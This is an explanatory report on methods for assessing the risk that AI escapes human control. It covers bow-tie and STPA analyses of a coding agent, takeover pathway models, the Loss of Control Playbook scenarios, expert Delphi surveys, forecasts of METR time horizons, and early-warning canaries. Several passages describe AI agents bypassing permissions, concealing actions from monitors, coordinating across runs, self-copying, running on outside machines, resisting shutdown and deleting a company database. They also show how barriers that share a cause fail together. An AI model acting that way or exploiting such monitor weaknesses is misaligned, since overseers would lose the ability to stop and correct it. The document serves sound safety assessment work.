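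The fishbone diagram works backwards from a bad event to its causes. The group draws the event as the head of a fish and the categories of causes as its bones, and keeps asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an example from aviation, the head is a failed tyre, one bone is equipment, and a cause on that bone is mismatched tyres, the result of replacing an old tyre with a newer version. For an agent that avoids being shut down during a test, Koessler and Schuett suggest bones for the model's abilities, the researchers and the test procedure. The test procedure bone leads to mundane questions, such as whether anyone is watching during a change of shift.

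A taxonomy sorts known risks into categories so that gaps become visible. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a table of this kind for AI accidents. One axis was the technical flaw. A system could exploit a badly specified goal, learn a goal that fitted its training but goes wrong elsewhere, or do both. The other axis was the path to catastrophe, either through one system that seeks power or through several that interact. When the researchers sorted the published scenarios into the six cells, two stayed empty, both for interacting systems that had learned the wrong goal. Analysts then have to work out whether each empty cell is a route nobody has thought about or a combination that cannot happen.

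In causal mapping, a group writes down events, clusters them, draws arrows to show which influences which, and looks for loops and for events with many arrows. The method suits competition between companies, where causes tend to form loops. A fishbone diagram cannot show loops because all its lines run towards the head. One causal map that Koessler and Schuett reproduce has an arrow from ineffective regulation to lower support for new regulation.

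The last two techniques concentrate on safeguards. Bow-tie analysis puts one undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers that should block each path from cause to consequence. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so it allows for accidents in which no single part has broken. The analyst asks who or what controls a process, on what information, and how each instruction could be unsafe.

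| Technique | When to use it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | The assessor needs a range of futures or an emergency plan | Anything outside the chosen driving forces |
| Taxonomy | Many risks are already on the table and someone has to look for gaps | Risks that fit no category |
| Fishbone diagram | There is one bad event and little time | Feedback, and causes in categories nobody drew |
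| Causal mapping | Causes influence each other | How likely anything is |
| Bow-tie analysis | Safeguards exist or are planned, and the question is whether they suffice | Interactions between causes or between barriers |
| STPA | People and software share control of a complex system | Influences from outside the boundary the analyst has drawn; it also takes long to learn |

Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the parts that prove complicated. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Others dispute this, and STPA may just find different causes, but that would still be a good reason to use it alongside a bow tie.

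### A coding agent in a bow tie

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent fix bugs in its code. The agent has internet access so that it can read documentation. It also has credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the company's code repository and cloud account. It works for hours at a time, and one engineer supervises several such runs.

The analyst first has to choose the central event. If it comes too late, such as "humanity has lost control", the company can do nothing with the diagram. If it comes too early, such as "the agent makes a mistake", the diagram covers everything. A workable choice is that the agent gets into a system nobody meant it to touch. The rest of the bow tie might look like this:

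- **Threats:** the agent treats a restriction as one more fault to work around; it follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page; its credentials open more than the task needs.
- **Preventive barriers:** a permission system refuses actions outside the task, and a monitor, which is a separate program, reads the agent's commands and halts the run if they look wrong.
- **Consequences:** the agent damages another company's systems, or leaves programs running that staff do not know about.
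- **Reactive barriers:** staff cancel the credentials, cut the network connection, search for whatever the agent started, and warn anyone affected.

The diagram is easy to draw, but it is also easy to fill with barriers that look more effective than they are. Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow tie for a model that copies itself during training, and list access controls both as a barrier to the copying and as a way to limit the damage. If the access controls have failed to prevent the copying, the analyst should not treat them as intact when assessing what would limit the damage.

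Numbers show how much the barriers seem to achieve. All of the following are invented for illustration. Say that a threat arises in 0.1 of runs, that the permission system fails to stop it with probability 0.1, and that the monitor fails with probability 0.05. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance of the central event is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per run,

or five cases in 10,000 runs. The multiplication is only correct if a failure of the permission system makes a failure of the monitor no more likely. The bow tie does not help to check this, because it shows the barriers side by side without showing what each of them depends on.

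### The same agent in STPA

An STPA analyst first identifies the losses to avoid, which here are harm to outsiders and a company losing the ability to stop its own agent. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. For instance, the agent might have access it does not need, or work where the monitor cannot detect its actions. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, such as that the agent must never work unmonitored.

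The analyst then draws the control loop. The engineer describes a task and sets the agent's permissions. The agent runs commands in the code store and on the internet. The engineer and the monitor receive a record of those commands, test results and the agent's own summary of its work. Using this information, the engineer or the monitor lets the run continue, narrows the permissions or halts the agent, but their understanding of what the agent is doing may be wrong.

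There are four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the actions that stop the agent, they give:

- **Not provided when needed:** the agent has left its task, but neither the engineer nor the monitor halts it, because the record looks normal.
- **Unsafe in its context:** the monitor halts the agent halfway through a change to a live database and leaves it broken.
- **Badly timed:** the engineer halts the agent an hour after it has used its credentials somewhere else.
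- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** staff block the agent's network access, then lift the block before they have found every program it started.

The broken database would probably not appear in the bow tie diagram, because the halt counts as a barrier there and barriers are assumed to help.

For each unsafe action, the analyst looks for causes. In an aviation example from the standard handbook, a pilot fails to brake by hand when the automatic brakes malfunction. One possible cause is that the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system operates, which gives two controllers false information at once. The coding agent has a similar weakness because the permission system and the monitor both rely on the engineer's task description to decide what the agent may do. If that description is too broad, both can treat an action that nobody intended as legitimate.

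Suppose this shared cause defeats both barriers with probability 0.04, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The chance of the central event becomes

0.1 × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0045 per run,

or about 45 cases in 10,000 runs, nine times the earlier figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. A third barrier that relies on the same task description would hardly help. A third barrier that does not, and that fails one time in ten, would cut the risk tenfold.

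Testing the barriers separately might not reveal the problem. If the measured failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 already include the shared cause, the true figure is still about 0.0041, but the test results look the same as they would for independent barriers. The company has to test both barriers on the same runs and count how often they fail together. It can also check whether any two barriers rely on the same data, underlying model or employee.

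### Pathway models for frontier AI

Others have since traced how control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could be lost, usually with simpler tools than STPA. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, distinguishes two classes of route. In one, a single system takes over suddenly, as with the paperclip maximiser. In the other, people gradually hand the economy and infrastructure to many connected systems, until humans can no longer manage without the systems, which can by then run on their own.

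Baum then lists seven characteristics that such systems may need. Six are capabilities: improving their own intelligence, planning against opposition, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. The seventh is a goal that would lead to a takeover with catastrophic results. He combines them in a deliberately simple equation,

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7),

in which R is the risk of catastrophe, the first factor is the chance that the six capabilities enable a takeover, and the second is the chance that the goals are of the dangerous kind. He warns that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The two factors also need the same care as the two barriers. If the training that makes systems capable also tends to give them dangerous goals, the second factor has to be the probability for capable systems, and a figure from today's weaker ones would be too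 low.

In July 2024, Baum judged that the language models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might require. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026, at least the hacking part of that judgement needs revising, though the break-ins are weaker evidence about the other capabilities. The list of capabilities will stay useful for longer than the judgement, because an assessor can go through it again for each new generation of models.

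Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a chain in which an event releases a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and leads to a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI system, the event is that it makes biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people are left without a livelihood or much say over their lives.

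The chains are useful mainly because they show where someone could intervene. Chin places most measures against sudden loss of control early in the chain, for example halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Early measures hardly work against gradual loss of control, because it starts with capabilities that people want. Most measures therefore have to come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

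The chains are weak evidence that control could be lost either suddenly or gradually. The sudden one comes from a work of fiction, as Chin acknowledges. Each chain shows one scenario among many and has no probabilities. The historical parallels are also loose. The Chilean coup of 1973 illustrates sudden loss of control, and the stock market's flash crash of 2010 illustrates gradual loss. Generals and trading programs can take control away from people who thought they had it, but neither case involved an AI system that overcame its overseers. Chin also models gradual loss of control as a chain, despite classing it as non-linear and recommending STPA for non-linear risks.

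### The twelve scenarios of the Loss of Control Playbook

The study by Stix and colleagues, also called the *Loss of Control Playbook*, grades loss of control as deviation, bounded or strict. They reviewed 130 works for passages that either described in detail how a bad outcome came about or argued closely that it could. Forty of these fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. They then kept only the twelve whose outcome was specific enough for them to estimate its cost.

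| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |
| AI releases a virus about as deadly as the Black Death | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down a network of automated companies, and decades of hardship follow | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| AI helps terrorist groups to release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
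| A security system locks out administrators across whole sectors | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| A military system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a conflict | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| Systems that manage the power grid cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI copies itself, steals from financial systems and bribes people | $3 billion | Bounded |

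The range of scenarios is useful to an assessor who associates loss of control only with extinction. Eight of the twelve are terrible or just expensive, but humanity survives and eventually stops the system. No scenario causes less than $1.4 billion in damage, which is where Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control. They infer that "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. That inference seems hasty, because researchers who write about future catastrophes have little reason to describe small ones.

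The cost estimates are rough. The figure for extinction is the average of two estimates, one that values each life at $50,000 and one that takes the world's total wealth. It is only four and a half times the cost of the virus, which would kill between a quarter and a third of humanity, so money evidently does not capture what is special about a loss from which nobody recovers. Stix and colleagues also use the same estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is very harmful but soon over. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure and list such events as a subject for further research.

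### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

The second part of the Playbook is more practical. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities could cause loss of control, what these consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore turn to three things that people outside the model can decide:

- the **deployment context**, which is the use of the system together with the place where it is used;
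- its **affordances**, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection;
- its **permissions**, which are what it may do with them.

How worrying a system is depends on both what it is used for and where. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less worrying than one that selects targets for it. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes settings.

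Stix and colleagues use the example of an AI assistant that manages someone's email. Its designers propose to give it access to the inbox, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and to let it read, send and delete messages and download attachments. Using their checklist, Stix and colleagues remove internet access, because the assistant can answer emails without it, and deletion, because the assistant can archive messages instead, which the user can undo. The assistant can see only which times are free in the calendar. Either it can attach files only from a folder that the user fills, or the user approves each message before it is sent.

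The scheme works well for the coding agent. If the company supplies a copy of the documentation, the agent may not need the open internet. Without internet access, it would avoid most planted instructions and be unable to reach most outside systems. The company can also limit the agent's credentials to a single code store and have them expire when the task ends. These changes make the threats rarer, so they help even when the barriers share a weakness. If a threat arose in 2% of runs instead of 10%, the illustrative risk would fall from about 45 to about 9 cases in 10,000 runs, even with the faulty task description still in place.

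Limiting an AI agent's access and the settings it works in makes it less useful, and Stix and colleagues doubt that companies and governments will keep these limits. They expect competition to push AI systems into more sensitive settings with more access, until a malfunction in some system would be enough to cause loss of control. They call this a "state of vulnerability". Since nobody can rule out a malfunction forever, they argue, society should assume that loss of control would eventually follow.

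The last step is doubtful. A risk that nobody can prove to be zero may still be very small, and whether it adds up to near certainty depends on how it changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access and ability grow, and the Playbook does not estimate either rate.

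### Missing routes and vivid ones

No list of routes is complete, and what it misses tends to depend on the method used to make it. The Playbook dropped 28 of its 40 scenarios because their outcomes were too vague to cost, and it left out cases where humans lose influence but survive. Vague and gradual routes may be no less likely than the others. Koessler and Schuett advise keeping at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and reviewing them every three or six months. It also helps to include people who do different jobs, since an engineer on night duty may know of a gap that researchers have missed.

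Published incidents are a good test of a diagram. For example, OpenAI's agents passed messages between separate runs. The bow tie for the coding agent would not have shown this, because it includes only one agent. The control loop would not have shown it either, even though one engineer supervises several runs. The analyst should add the link between the runs and then check whether the permission system and the monitor would detect it.

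The opposite mistake is to assume a scenario is likely because it is vivid. Four of the Playbook's twelve scenarios end in extinction, but that doesn't show how probable extinction is. Stix and colleagues give no likelihoods, and they point out that the harm from extinction is easy to quantify, so more extinction scenarios passed their filter. People can make the same mistake with detailed stories such as the perfect storm of 2035. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely to follow from the one before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full.

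Critics of such scenarios can misuse the same arithmetic by splitting a route into so many steps that it looks negligible, especially if they treat the steps as independent when one cause could bring about several of them. Many unlikely routes can also add up. If there are fifty independent routes, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one occurs is about 5%. For each step, the assessor should therefore record what it depends on and what evidence there is for it, and leave the probability blank if there is no evidence.

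Assessors also have to decide how much of this analysis to publish, because a detailed bow tie diagram shows an attacker where the barriers are weak. Koessler and Schuett want companies to protect such diagrams, and Baum deliberately limited the detail in his list of characteristics for a similar reason. A parliament usually needs only the general route to loss of control and the type of barrier, while the developer and a few trusted reviewers work with the full version.

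## Collecting and combining expert judgement

A bow-tie diagram shows how an AI agent could get past its safeguards, but assessors still have to estimate how likely each step is. Tests can supply some of those figures. There are no past cases of a lasting loss of control to count, so assessors ask experts. Putting the experts in one room tends to work badly, because junior people hesitate to contradict senior ones and the group moves towards the view of whoever sounds most certain. The Delphi survey, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids some of this by keeping the experts apart and their answers anonymous.

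### Running a Delphi survey

The organiser first chooses the panel, which may well affect the result more than any later step. A survey on loss of control needs people who build AI agents and people who defend networks against intruders. It would also benefit from a few people who have run power stations or air traffic control and know how operators lose track of automated systems. People who think the subject is overblown are the hardest to recruit, since they rarely want to spend hours on a questionnaire about it. The organiser should at least record who declined, and could ask them for a quick answer to the main question.

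The next step is to write the questions. "Will humans lose control of AI in the next few years?" would not work, because two people could watch the same events and still disagree about the answer. A better version would be "By 31 December 2028, will a developer or a national authority have publicly confirmed that an AI agent kept running for more than seven days after its developer tried to stop it?" This version specifies a date, an event and a source of evidence. Its drawback is that a case a company keeps secret counts as a "no", so the answers partly measure how open companies are.

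The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are people with a strong record of predicting events. One question in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) asks in which year at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will first report valuations of $10 billion each, in 2025 dollars. The question is a good model because it gives exact figures, so nobody will need to argue about what "tiny but valuable" means.

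The same institute also had to correct its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic found an error in how it had handled a question about people's later opinions. It is easy to mistake a prediction about opinions for a probability of the event itself. For example, if every panellist predicts that 30% of the panel will one day describe AI progress as rapid, they don't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress. They may all be certain that progress will be moderate and that a minority will exaggerate.

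In the first round, experts give numbers and reasons. The organiser then sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and asks again. Two or three rounds are usual. Answers often move closer together, but this is a good sign only if experts changed their answers because of an argument. Some get tired of being the outlier, so it helps to ask anyone who changes an answer why they did.

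### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of some event at 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 8.7% and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. A less familiar method is to average the odds geometrically. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three answers become 1/99, 5/95 and 20/80. The cube root of their product is

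(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.051,

and converting back gives 0.051 / 1.051, or about 4.9%.

The mean of the experts' estimates makes sense if one of the experts is probably right and nobody knows which. It also suits decisions about expected damage, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 20% contributes most of the risk when the other estimates are much lower. However, a single alarmed panellist can raise the mean a lot.

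Extreme answers barely change the median, which protects it from careless or strategic ones. But the median would still be 5% if the third expert had said 20% because of a real flaw that the other two had missed.

The geometric mean of the odds suits small probabilities, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters but barely affects the ordinary mean. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result doubles everyone's odds, the organiser gets 9.3% whether the update comes before or after combining the answers. With the ordinary mean, the two orders give 14.9% and 16.0%. However, if any expert answers "zero", the combined result is zero, whatever the others think.

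| Three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 20% | 8.7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 5% | 1.1% |

The choice of method can change the recommendation. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk entirely and costs 6% of the damage that would otherwise occur if the risk materialised. The mean of the original three answers would justify buying it, but the other two figures would not. The organiser should therefore choose the method before seeing any answers and publish the individual answers afterwards. None of the methods corrects for experts who all got their view from the same report.

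A single figure also doesn't show how much experts disagree. If ten experts estimate 1% and ten estimate 40%, the mean is 20.5%, which none of them believes. The assessor should show both clusters and explain why the two groups disagree.

Disagreement between experts is easily confused with the uncertainty of each one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it comes this century at all, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range shows how unsure a typical panellist is, but the panellists could differ from one another by much more or much less. Summaries easily lose such details. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's blog post on another survey left out nuance from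 the full report, though Good Judgment, a forecasting company, has a stake in how people see human forecasters.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

The Karlsruhe project's Delphi survey has no published results, but a broader one does. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

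For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. This is better than asking for one level, because an expert can indicate that a risk will probably do little damage but might do a great deal. The experts did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, and they accept that different experts may have pictured different policies.

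"Catastrophic" harms include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, and a worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during a pilot because some harms already exceed that amount every year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". An expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of an expensive cyberattack rather than extinction.

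| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new measures, five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The estimates fell more for risks that started higher, which may mean that people can do more about those risks or only that their estimates had more room to fall.

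The list has no separate category for loss of control. The closest match is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, but the "dangerous capabilities" category includes systems that spread copies of themselves, and other categories cover interacting agents and people who hand over too many decisions. These categories overlap, so an assessor can't add them up. An assessor also needs the full distribution of severity as well as the average. AI with conflicting goals is not among the five risks with the highest average severity, yet its chance of catastrophe is about the same as that of competitive dynamics, which is among the five.

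The written comments explain some of the disagreement about that risk. According to the summary returned to the panel, some experts thought misaligned systems might carry out long cyberattacks by 2030, while others said that AI has no goals of its own. One panellist objected to the second view, arguing that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters, whether or not machines have minds. Part of the dispute was therefore about what "goal" means, which a second round can reveal. Saeri and colleagues still found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

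The figures are panel means, so a minority with very high answers could account for much of their size. The data are public, so readers can calculate medians instead.

The selection of the panel is a bigger problem. The researchers invited 826 people from their database and through nominations by colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on an open form or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to the field, but they chose their own areas of expertise and gave detailed ratings only for those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 claiming expertise on AI that pursues its own goals. People who specialise in a danger may know more about it, but they may also have chosen it because it worried them. Only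 nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. Losing a fifth of a panel is not unusual, but if the people who left held different views, the last round will overstate how much the panel agreed. The later questionnaires also came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saves time but makes it easy to leave an answer unchanged. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. They then argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, which relies on that threshold more than their warning justifies.

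### Asking about policies

An assessor deciding which law to recommend needs a different kind of survey, such as a Policy Delphi, in which the organiser looks for the reasons behind disagreement rather than trying to reach a consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI policy in 2024. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff.

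Ojanen and colleagues' most useful technique was to ask experts to rate many statements for both likelihood and desirability. Of the experts, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable or very desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. About half wanted severe restrictions on ever larger models for safety reasons, while 9% expected them. The researchers call this a gap between desirability and probability. A survey that asked only which policies experts support would have missed it, and a parliament might have received a list of popular measures with no information about the obstacles to them.

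The second round was about how to keep the EU AI Act useful as the technology changes. Giving enforcement authorities enough money and staff ranked first, with 84% of participants calling it important. Writing the law so that it does not depend on a particular technology, an approach popular with EU policymakers, got 61%. For recommendations on loss of control, this suggests that a duty to test AI agents may matter less than whether the regulator can afford to hire people who understand the results.

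The format of the question also affected the answers. Several respondents praised citizen participation in their comments, but the panel ranked it last among the priorities. Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions after the first round because people found them hard to answer.

The study is a fairly loose Delphi. The organisers passed on only general findings between rounds and let new people join for the second, so just 12 of its 19 respondents had answered the first. They had a fair reason, which was to get a wide range of views, but this design can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading the others' arguments. Each person also makes up about 5% of a round, and industry supplied two respondents in the first and one in the second. The panel's strong dislike of self-regulation by industry might have been weaker with more industry respondents.

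### How well panels have forecast

Nobody can yet score a forecast about catastrophe by 2030, but forecasts about AI progress can be scored sooner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed four times out of five. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

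On 8 May, while people were still filling in the survey, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the horizon had grown by nearly as much as the median expert expected in eight months.

The forecast was cautious even when it was made. In it, the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, doubling about every seven months. METR's chart had shown a doubling every four months, and at that rate the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. The median expert also expected the first eight-hour horizon in 2030, but if the four-month trend continued from May, it would arrive before the end of 2026.

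In early September, the May result was still the latest on METR's chart, but METR had not published horizons for several newer models, including GPT-5.5. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results on the new tasks are not strictly comparable with the panel's starting figure of 1.5 hours, so whoever scores the forecast will have to say which version of the task set counts.

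Time horizons are also a rough measure, even when reported as precisely as "3 hours and 6 minutes". The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same holds for the 80% figure, this correction alone would raise the May result to about four hours, above the median forecast. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This gives some support to experts who expected growth to slow.

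Other forecasts also have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back on a 2025 survey. Scores on a cybersecurity test rose faster than the survey's forecasters as a group had expected, while public attention to AI grew more slowly. Some individual forecasters expected too much progress on tests of programming and AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

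Experts can also overestimate AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI does in real research. By his account, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. A panel can make both errors at once, underestimating how well AI will do on a test while overestimating how well it will do the work that the test is meant to represent.

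The record is even less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Being right about next year's test scores is some evidence of good judgement, but a parliament could not safely treat it as proof of skill at estimating the probability that civilisation will end.

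### The objection of false precision

The Delphi study of 272 experts is a good example of the false precision that Bareis and colleagues complained about. Its figure for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, with a confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval only shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but a hurried reader may think the true risk almost certainly lies within it. If the experts all share a mistaken assumption, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true risk.

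People also quote numbers without their conditions. For example, "Experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe" leaves out the $100 billion threshold, the assumption of no new safeguards and the fact that many panellists put themselves forward. A critic could reasonably say that describing the risk in words instead of numbers would have been more honest.

But nobody can check a forecast made in vague words. If the panel had said in April that AI would make "considerable progress" on long tasks by December, it would have been right whatever happened. Because it said 3.4 hours, anyone could see within weeks that it had probably been too cautious. Vague words also let people believe they agree when one of them means 2% by "a real possibility" and another means 30%. A government that refuses to pay for a safeguard has in effect judged the risk too small to justify the cost, even if no one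 wrote down a figure.

The reply is weaker for rare events. If an expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the expert may still have been right. A set of such forecasts is easier to check. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual, and six others at least a 5% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore at least two, whether or not the risks are linked. If none occurs, the panel's figures will look too high, although a single common cause could have prevented all 24 catastrophes, and governments may have acted in the meantime.

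So the objection is a good reason to change how assessors present probabilities, but not to give them up. An assessor could drop the decimals, write "roughly one in five" and define catastrophe in the same sentence. The range of individual answers should come next, with the main reasons people gave for the high and low ones. Asking the same panel a few questions that will resolve within a year would also help, because lawmakers could see how accurate its members were before relying on the answers that nobody can check in time.

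## Choosing and watching early warning signs

A model released a month after an expert survey can make the survey's answers out of date. Between surveys, assessors can watch for early warning signs that a risk is coming closer. They should choose the signs in advance, because after an accident almost anything that happened beforehand looks like a warning.

### Artificial canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses "canaries" to mean milestones in AI research that warn of a much bigger change, after the birds coal miners once kept underground to warn them of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone argued that surveys asking experts for dates can't show why they disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress collect plenty of measurements, but in their view nobody had systematically worked out which ones matter most.

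The method starts with an event that somebody already worries about, and it doesn't cover how to choose one. Researchers then ask experts what still stands in the way of that event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking each expert only about what they know from daily work. A machine learning researcher may have no special insight into how human-level AI could be reached, but does know where today's methods fail. A psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each of these limitations then counts as a milestone. Interviews are good for collecting milestones, and a survey of a larger group can check which ones are widely accepted.

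Next, the experts draw a causal graph of the milestones, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottlenecks that block progress toward something important.

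To monitor early warning signs, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest forecasting platforms, automatic searches for new publications, and discussions with the citizens the technology would affect. An assessor should also name the office responsible for each sign, since otherwise everyone may assume someone else is watching it.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations is election manipulation. They would interview people who run online political campaigns or fake accounts and know what still holds them back. If these people say that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, language experts would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs. One canary might be sentiment analysis, the ability to detect feelings in text.

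The other illustration is AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks. It draws on interviews with 25 experts about what current methods lacked. Cremer and Whittlestone found three candidate canaries: representations that separate an input into parts a system can recombine, flexible memory, and the use of concepts not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They drew this map themselves, without a group of experts, and call it far from definitive.

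The method assumes a delay between a canary and the advances it warns of. That assumption is now in doubt because many skills of language models improved together as developers trained larger models on more text. Someone watching sentiment analysis alone might have had little warning of fluent chatbots. Cremer and Whittlestone foresaw that one breakthrough could quickly lead to others. They also warned that a good map of milestones could speed up the research it was meant to help monitor.

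### A small graph for loss of control

Suppose the event of concern is that an AI agent keeps running for more than seven days after its developer tried to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) covers several behaviours that could serve as milestones, including learning to deceive, concealing reasoning and preserving goals. The graph below has six milestones, and its arrows are illustrative guesses that a group of experts would want to change.

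| Milestone | What agents can do | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Finish technical work that takes a human expert several days | Bypassing restrictions, coordination, outside computers |
| Test recognition | Tell a test from real use | Concealment |
| Bypassing restrictions | Get past limits on their network access or permissions | Coordination, outside computers |
| Coordination | Work together across runs meant to stay separate | Concealment |
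| Concealment | Hide their actions from monitors | The event |
| Outside computers | Keep running on machines the developer does not control | The event |

The ability to do long tasks has the most outgoing arrows, so it counts as a canary under this method. It is a rather poor warning sign on its own, because developers want agents that can do long tasks and will keep building them whether or not any agent resists being stopped.

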